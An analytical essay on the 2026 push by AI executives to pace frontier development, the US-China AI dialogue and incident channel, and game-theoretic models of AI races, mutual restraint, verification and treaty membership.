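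*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other three executives in Grace's argument replied within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not among the three.

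This was an advance in shared risk perception, because all four had now publicly endorsed pacing on the same day and could see what the others had written. But they had not agreed on what should slow down or by how much. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did only that could keep using its hidden models to build stronger ones, which is the process that alarms Amodei.

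### Interest and conviction

Sceptics pointed out how much the companies stood to gain. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors can take a warning that AI may soon be able to take over the internet as a sign that the product is powerful. An agreed limit could also help Anthropic by keeping the companies in their current order. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they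 are supposed to restrain.

The industry also had a political motive. Members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly committing to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

The best evidence that the warnings are sincere is what some of the speakers gave up. On the day the essay appeared, Fortune released an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Cynics say such warnings are meant to help a share offering. Companies postpone offerings for many reasons, so the delay doesn't prove sincerity, but an insincere executive would have been less likely to announce it. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, however,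 reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with American regulators.

Anthropic has also made some sacrifices. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reports that it has begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law would bind Anthropic too, though it could burden smaller rivals more. By his own account, the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He was working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, so his concern predates the commercial motive. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

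Both readings are probably partly right, and self-interest can help coordination, because a company that profits from a common limit has a reason to keep to it. But that reason lasts only while the company is ahead, and it gives the companies behind no reason to join. The pauses that some companies ordered and the voluntary White House Accord they signed in September are harder to judge by motive alone, because their value depends on whether the companies keep to them.

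### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump rejected a slowdown. He answered Amodei's proposal with "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Before President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's remark at the White House that AI development must stay under human control.

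Officials were already talking, though. In May the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety. They held their first AI dialogue shortly before the summit, within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews reprinted the wording of both governments in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026):

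| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incidents** | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

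Apart from the name, the two texts differ only slightly. The American one sets November as the deadline for the next exchange, and the Chinese one sets it as the date. The American side claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the report by China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. Trump told reporters that he dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it means fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 29 September he signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In official American usage, "super intelligence" therefore means AI of any kind. Setting up this dialogue was not an admission by either government that systems far beyond human ability are near or dangerous.

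Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

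A channel of this kind could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally got into Chinese infrastructure, Washington could use the channel to assure Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But using the channel doesn't require either side to slow its AI development. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, ruled out anything more ambitious, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

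Bessent described a slightly larger agenda on 10 November. In prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Exchanging test methods would not commit either side to using them, but it comes close to the second deal on Amodei's list.

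Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The White House had not published an account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared, so the evidence for the pledge came only from the Chinese side. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that officials had set the next formal dialogue for 27 November.

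### Agreement that stops short of a remedy

By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments and most of the leading developers had acknowledged that AI carries serious risks, but they had not agreed on how large those risks are. Amodei gave a date for one disaster and estimated that it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The September texts contain no estimate, and a government can discuss "risks and benefits" while believing that the risks are small.

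They also disagree about what causes the danger. Amodei blames commercial competition and the growing automation of AI research. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, treated his essay as part of the danger to China. In a passage that Alberto quotes, it accused him of trying to curb Chinese AI development and preserve American hegemony. Trump instead described an attempt to hold back the United States, saying after the September summit, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot."

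They disagree most about the remedy. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. This fits his argument that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, because restrictions should lengthen that lead. But the restrictions also give Beijing a reason to see the whole plan as hostile. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

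Trump's refusals, like anyone's promises, are weak evidence because they were easy to make. He said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" the day after his summit with Xi had produced the incident channel. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent said that the talks were possible because America was in the lead. Trump put that lead at a year or more and gave it as his reason for not opening up to China. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, similarly told AFP that confidence in the lead gives Trump room to approve discussions. Chan still thought an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspected that the September summit had already achieved about as much as relations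 between the two countries would allow, since China is close enough to believe that it can catch up.

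## Race models in which every player knows the danger

Developers and governments might still race even if they all accepted the same estimate of the danger and knew that the others did too. Several researchers have built models of an AI race in which the players know how dangerous it is and run the risk anyway. Such models can't predict what real companies will do, but they can show when a shared view of the risk leads to restraint.

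### How the runner-up limits the leader's caution

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

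A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let *D* be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. The runner-up would then win, and its payoff would be about *s* − *D*, the chance that its less careful AI works. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays when

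*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The runner-up then has no reason to overtake, because its expected payoff is 0.3 if it overtakes and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it stays behind. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the runner-up would overtake, because it would get 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.36 by staying behind.

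Both teams know the odds and neither makes a mistake. Yet if they are exactly tied and there is any enmity between them, the formula gives a safety level of zero, which means certain disaster. Real companies would probably not cut safety to zero, but the result matches Roussel and colleagues' finding that racing dominates when two sides are close.

### More teams and more information

To study races with more teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and an enmity of 1:

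| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability, even its own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 33% | 67% |
| **Every team knows all of them** | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Each team is also less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter and it has less reason to be careful. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

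In the model, more information is harmful because teams that know they are nearly level cut safety the most. This counts against the hope that transparency will calm the race, although the information here is about capabilities, not compliance, since the model includes no agreement. But an inspector who checks whether a rival is keeping a promise may also learn how close that rival is in capability.

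*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result about the number of competitors with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, yet firms still race. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe hits firms whether or not they take part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

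The model offers another explanation for why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. They could sincerely believe it is dangerous and also have a selfish reason to want a rule that binds everyone, because such a rule would relieve the pressure on their own firms to neglect safety. The model also complicates proposals to limit computing power, because in a market with few firms, additional resources can make the race safer by letting each firm pursue both safety and speed.

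### A catastrophe that cancels out

A firm might be expected to stop if the catastrophe were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players can deploy an AI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. The AI works safely with probability π, and otherwise each player suffers a loss of *C*, whoever deployed it. If it works, the loser gets a share *S* of the prize. The payoffs are

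- for deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*C* − *I*
- for letting the rival deploy first: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*C*

The term for the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Suppose that the AI is worth 60 and costs 10, that it works half the time, and that the loser gets nothing:

| | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy first** | −30 | −480 |
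| **Let the rival deploy first** | −50 | −500 |
| **Advantage of deploying first** | 20 | 20 |

Deploying first is better by 20 in both columns. With these numbers, a player wants to beat its rival whenever the prize is worth more than 20, but it can expect a gain only when the prize exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a loss. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, and with a catastrophic loss of 1,000 it extends to 1,020.

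The result depends on the loser getting almost none of the prize while suffering any catastrophe in full. Waiting only lets a rival deploy a system that is just as dangerous. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike can expect to survive. There, the damage from war counts only against striking first, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

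The table has no row for neither player deploying, because Tan assumes that the race is under way and the rival is about to act. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −30 or −50, so a player who trusted its rival to wait would wait too. Inside the suicide region the players are in a stag hunt, and a believable promise to wait could keep them from deploying. Tan is too quick to dismiss voluntary pauses on the ground that they leave the payoffs unchanged. He accepts a version of this point when he discusses monitoring. If a leader can confirm that its rival is far from being able to deploy, it can be careful. But if monitoring shows that one side is close, he expects the other to rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

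Worry can even speed up the race if each player trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a player thinks that its own AI would work with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. It would then expect going first to cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 if a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100. That covers the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy however small the prize. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in how Altman, Musk and Amodei have justified joining the race. By the same formula, a player who thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to hold back.

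Tan predicts that a warning incident will not slow the race unless it leads to new rules about liability or sharing the prize. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach is only limited evidence against this, because Tan's model describes the last step before one side wins everything, and OpenAI was not giving up a prize of that kind by pausing.

If everyone comes to see a catastrophe as worse, teams become more careful in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, but nothing changes in Tan's model. Suppose that each team in *Racing to the Precipice* values its own success at 100, a rival's at 60 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 40/100, or 0.4, and with a lead of 0.2 the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams now value a disaster at −100, their enmity falls to 40/200, or 0.2, and the leader can choose full safety. The two models differ because the runner-up in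 *Racing to the Precipice* makes the world safer by staying behind, as the AI that wins is then the more careful one. Whether greater fear produces restraint therefore depends on whether a developer believes its own restraint would reduce the danger.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models three companies during a "takeoff", the period between the arrival of an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research but also more months of living with dangerous systems.

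The companies go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. Each company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds (the hazard externality). The companies also compete for commercial leadership, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning the prize.

Gan compares the forces by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts the delay. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough, because the companies lose only that much by getting their profits a month later. A company that counts only a third of the danger needs a reduction of 0.75 per cent. The contest raises this to 8.3 per cent, 33 times the figure under the common rule.

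| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three companies race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Speed no longer helps to win the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule, delay of at most 12 months** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each company first has to count all the danger that its own research adds, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. Each factor multiplies the effect of the other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

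The common rule almost stops capability research for nearly six years, and the benefit is much smaller if the companies will accept only a year's delay. The rule is this strict even though it maximises only the three companies' combined payoff and ignores everyone else's losses. All three would be better off with it by their own selfish standards, but it would not hold as a voluntary pledge, because each company would gain by speeding up again while the others kept their word.

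A company that restrains itself alone achieves little. If one of the three adopts the strict limit, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction 27 per cent as large as the common rule would achieve. UChicago News gives a more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, and all can end up better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small compared with the rest of a company's value, rivals react to a little restraint by speeding up.

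None of these figures is an estimate. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would use half their computing power for capability research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce that result if the other inputs were right. It can't show that competition is why real companies use that much. This is a single-author working paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and then checked the output himself.

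The results depend heavily on those inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent, and the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the gap on average, down from 65. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the calculation no longer works, because companies with so little to fear would do more than the assumed amount of research even without a contest. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave 10 per cent. That answer was about all future AI, not only a takeoff at full speed, but it shows that many experts may not accept the numbers behind the main result.

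Gan also models a case in which every company spends 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent. The companies then put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53.6 per cent if they race and 4.1 per cent under a common rule. The extra safety work helps, but a faster race cancels part of the benefit. For this reason, he expects the White House Accord, which has audits but no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

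### What happens when the premises change

These models assume that winning is worth much more than losing, though in few of them does the loser get as little as in Tan's, where it gets almost nothing. In Gan's baseline, a company with a year's lead over two rivals who are level with each other wins only 55 per cent of the time. Making a head start half as decisive reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings secret, and publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals.

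Companies could also agree in advance to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adapts the model of Armstrong and colleagues so that the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 1 and the winner gives away half its profits. If the teams value those causes as much as their own profits, this in effect halves enmity, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous, which supports the optimist. But their clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so a single holdout can block it. A winner might also become powerful enough to ignore its promise. The loser may also need a large share. In Tan's example where catastrophe means a loss of 100, the suicide region disappears only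 when the loser gets about 45 per cent of the prize.

The models also assume that safety work slows a team down. Rendall and colleagues agree, writing that ignoring safety makes AGI "faster and easier" to develop. If skimping on safety gained a team very little, the danger would be much smaller. In the race between two fully informed teams with an enmity of 1, raising µ from 2 to 10, which makes skimping less useful, reduces the chance of disaster from 42 to 10 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, though they admit that this depends largely on the technology. The assumption that going slower is safer can also be wrong. In Gan's model, if researchers learned nothing about safety during a delay, a slower takeoff would only mean more time exposed to danger, and even a common rule would not slow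 it.

Finally, the players' motives are fixed, and they calculate perfectly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, drop the perfect calculation and let players copy strategies that seem successful. Unsafe players move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings. Suppose that being unsafe makes them 50 per cent faster and the final prize is close. The players as a group are better off being safe if the chance of a setback is above 33 per cent, but safe behaviour spreads only if it is above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe behaviour spreads and leaves the players worse off than if they had all been safe. At 10 per cent, unsafe behaviour is best for the group, because the model treats a disaster as nothing worse than losing one's winnings. In a long race, where the income along the way matters more than the final prize, safe behaviour does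 better unless setbacks and detection are both unlikely.

Motives can change as well. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce their enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects, but fear of the other side can increase it. Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Real competitors can also watch each other and adjust, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* make a single choice. In models that allow such adjustment, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) by Fudenberg and Koh, two selfish firms can both choose to pause.

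## Models of mutual restraint, hidden progress and treaty membership

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both men sound like players in a stag hunt, who want to hold back if the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, starts from this exchange and shows when selfish firms that can watch each other and respond would restrain themselves without any government.

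### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, never falls as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

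One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. Pacing then means developing at half speed. If both firms pace, each loses half the growth from its own progress but also suffers only half the damage from its rival's, so the growth of its profits falls by

(1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5.

A firm that paces while its rival races loses the growth and still suffers all the damage:

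(1 − *g*)α = 0.5 × 2 = 1.

These two costs are the dividing lines between three outcomes:

| Hazard from racing | What is stable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | Racing only | Even joint pacing costs more than the danger it removes |
| **0.5 to 1** | Racing or pacing | Each firm does best by doing what the other does |
| **Above 1** | Pacing only | A firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival races |

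In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. With a hazard of 0.9, a firm that is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold gets 0.345 from racing, in units of its current profits. If it paces until its rival catches up and both then pace together, it gets 0.370. If the rival races on, the leader has to resume racing without its lead and gets 0.340. By the condition from Askell and colleagues, pacing has the higher expected payoff if the leader sees more than about a 17 per cent chance that its rival will pace too.

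This supports the optimist, but pacing in this model requires the leader to give up its whole lead by waiting while the follower races to draw level. Amodei's plan, by contrast, has the democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Pacing also has to start before capabilities are too far above the threshold. A system that is already too capable stays dangerous during a pause, so if safety needs a long time to catch up, the firms prefer to race even under the strategy the paper calls pacing.

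Unlike in Tan's model, a greater danger makes restraint easier here, because a leader that slows down removes the danger for as long as it stays in front. Patience and faster safety research also favour pacing, but research alone may not be enough. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. The model assumes that firms care only about profits, and executives who also care about the public or their own survival would pace more readily.

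### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far each firm has seen the other's capability immediately, but real companies can use a model internally before they release it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a delay between building a model and deploying it, and only deployment earns money, creates risk and shows the rival what the firm has. A firm that has promised to pace can now race in secret for the length of the delay. Its rival starts racing when it finds out, but the cheater keeps the lead it has built.

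With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula gives these payoffs for two firms that start level:

| Delay before the rival can see progress | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for cheating** | 0.345 | 0.377 | 0.395 | 0.410 |
| **Payoff for pacing** | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Cheating becomes profitable once the delay exceeds about 0.61. The unit of time is arbitrary, so this figure can't be converted into months. When the hazard is below 0.5, pacing is unstable at any delay, and when it is above 1, pacing can be stable at any delay. But for two firms that start level, joint racing is also an equilibrium, whatever the delay. The danger depends on the more capable firm, so a firm that slows down alone loses profit without reducing the danger. For the case with no delay, the paper also requires racing to be the best choice for a firm that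 is ahead, and racing fails this stricter test when the hazard is above 1.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release. This supports the order of Amodei's plan, which puts evaluators before limits on speed. Their suggestion seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams cut safety most when they knew how close their rivals were. But the teams in that model choose only once. If they could still react, the same knowledge would let each team respond to a breach before the rival gained from it.

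*Racing to Ruin* is less encouraging about transparency. In its model, each firm develops at full speed until it stops permanently. Only development is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can enjoy their profits safely. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the hazard outweighs the gain from moving ahead of a rival that has stopped. At that point, if one firm stopped, the other would too, so either can stop first without being left behind. The firms can still develop the technology further than a monopolist would.

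If one firm stops racing and its rival learns of it late, the firm that stopped falls behind while the rival keeps endangering both. When the delay is long enough, neither may dare to stop, and they can race until disaster. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, racing brings disaster after one period on average, but the firms can fail to stop in this way only if the news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive. They tolerate such long delays because they value a safe future about eight times as much as racing. With faster news, both eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, which prolongs the race.

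This assumes that each firm knows the other is willing to stop. Suppose instead that each sees only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing, and thinks that it will otherwise race whatever happens. If news takes more than 2.3 periods on average, two willing firms can still stop together. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, they never stop, because news is now fast enough that each loses little by racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below 0.56 periods, a firm gains by stopping first unless its rival is likely enough to do so, and coordination becomes possible again. Even with instant news, the chance that two willing firms race forever can be as high as 30 per cent, but it falls to at most 0.2 per cent if each sees a 50 per cent chance that the other is willing.

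A shared view of the risk therefore matters even where verification is good. A developer that believes the danger is imaginary behaves much like the rival that never stops, and one that only appears to believe this can have the same effect.

Both of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI, because a company that pauses can start again and a system that already exists may stay dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the danger persists after everyone has stopped, only further increases in risk restrain the firms. A uniformly higher danger then prolongs the race, because firms that expect to be ruined anyway have less to lose.

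### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons mainly because inspectors would learn more than whether a state is keeping its promise. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why such limits are rare, because a government that wants to prove its compliance could often let inspectors in.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and another monitors it. Inspections must be intrusive enough that the first state expects to be caught if it cheats, but not so revealing that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack or win an arms race than keep to the deal. Suppose cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a 70 per cent chance of detecting it. If inspections that thorough would also show the monitoring state how to win a war, no deal is possible. If inspections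 become that revealing only when the chance of detection reaches 90 per cent, any level between 70 and 90 will work. Without this trade-off, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman also analyse a version where both sides can arm, which is closer to an AI race, and their main results still hold.

Their historical cases show how much depends on whether a state can let others check its weapons without exposing other secrets. In the 1990s, the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning how he was protected, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after it had given up the weapons, and Washington took this as evidence that it still had some. Between the world wars, the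 great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit air forces, because a factory for civilian aircraft could switch to bombers and inspections would have exposed how poorly Britain was prepared for war. In the 1980s, American negotiators found a way to check a Soviet missile factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

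Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but it doesn't show that it explains most failures to reach a deal, since several other things can prevent one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal. Trump's refusal to slow down is an obstacle of that kind, and better inspections would not remove it.

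The trade-off should be mild if an AI agreement limits something visible from outside. If training the most capable models requires huge data centres, as Katzke and Futerman expect, states could count those sites much as they once counted battleships. The trade-off should be severe if an agreement limits what happens inside the data centres, because one that serves customers may look like one that trains a forbidden model. Inspectors might have to examine code, training records and the models themselves, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. What they learned could help a rival catch up, steal a model or sabotage the site. This fits Amodei's view that a speed limit on self-improving AI would be the hardest deal to make with China. Verifying that limit would require evidence about research, which there is no obvious way to get by satellite.

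Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder at civilian sites in a country with a free press, where there are fewer secrets to protect, than at military sites in a closed state. An American commercial data centre would therefore be easier to open to inspection than a Chinese military one, or an American one used for classified work. Civilian use also creates a problem because, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception*, states that want to curb a military technology do not want to lose its valuable civilian applications.

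A third party could help by reporting only whether the inspected side has kept its promise. Evaluators embedded in companies could do this, and what they saw would presumably expose a company to less risk of military attack than it would a state. But a monitor is useful only if both sides trust it to be impartial and keep secrets. An American evaluator might satisfy OpenAI and Anthropic but be unacceptable to Beijing.

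### How many parties would join

Verification does not restrain a party that never made a commitment. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem for environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an agreement between sovereign states. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a version of the model that is simple enough to work through by hand.

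Suppose there are ten parties. Holding back lowers a party's payoff by 1 and raises every party's payoff, including its own, by 0.3. A party that holds back alone loses 0.7, so none holds back. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.

| Parties holding back | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to each party that holds back** | – | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Payoff to each party that does not** | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | – |

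A group of four is the smallest that gains from an agreement, and it is stable. If one member left, the other three would lose 0.1 each by staying in the agreement, so they would abandon it, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.2. A fifth party has no reason to join, because it would get 0.5 as a member and gets 1.2 by staying out. Six parties therefore remain free riders, and the ten together gain 8 out of a possible 20.

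Barrett assumes that every member keeps its word, so better inspections would not bring in the other six. Threats don't enlarge the group either. If the game is repeated and a member cheats once, the others can punish it by not holding back for one round while the cheater makes amends by holding back alone. This gives each punisher 0.3. Forgiving the cheater would give each of them 0.2 in a group of four, so they punish it, but 0.5 in a group of five, so they would rather forgive, and the cheater can count on that. The same doubt applies to the threat in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* to race forever after discovering a breach, because the firms might prefer to start pacing again. Barrett finds that two players can always sustain cooperation with a milder punishment, so the objection is serious mainly when there are more parties.

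His most discouraging result is that agreements achieve the smallest share of the possible gain where cooperation would be most valuable. Changing only the benefit in the ten-party example gives:

| Benefit of one party's restraint to each party | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members of a stable treaty** | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total gain from that treaty** | 1.8 | 8 | 10 |
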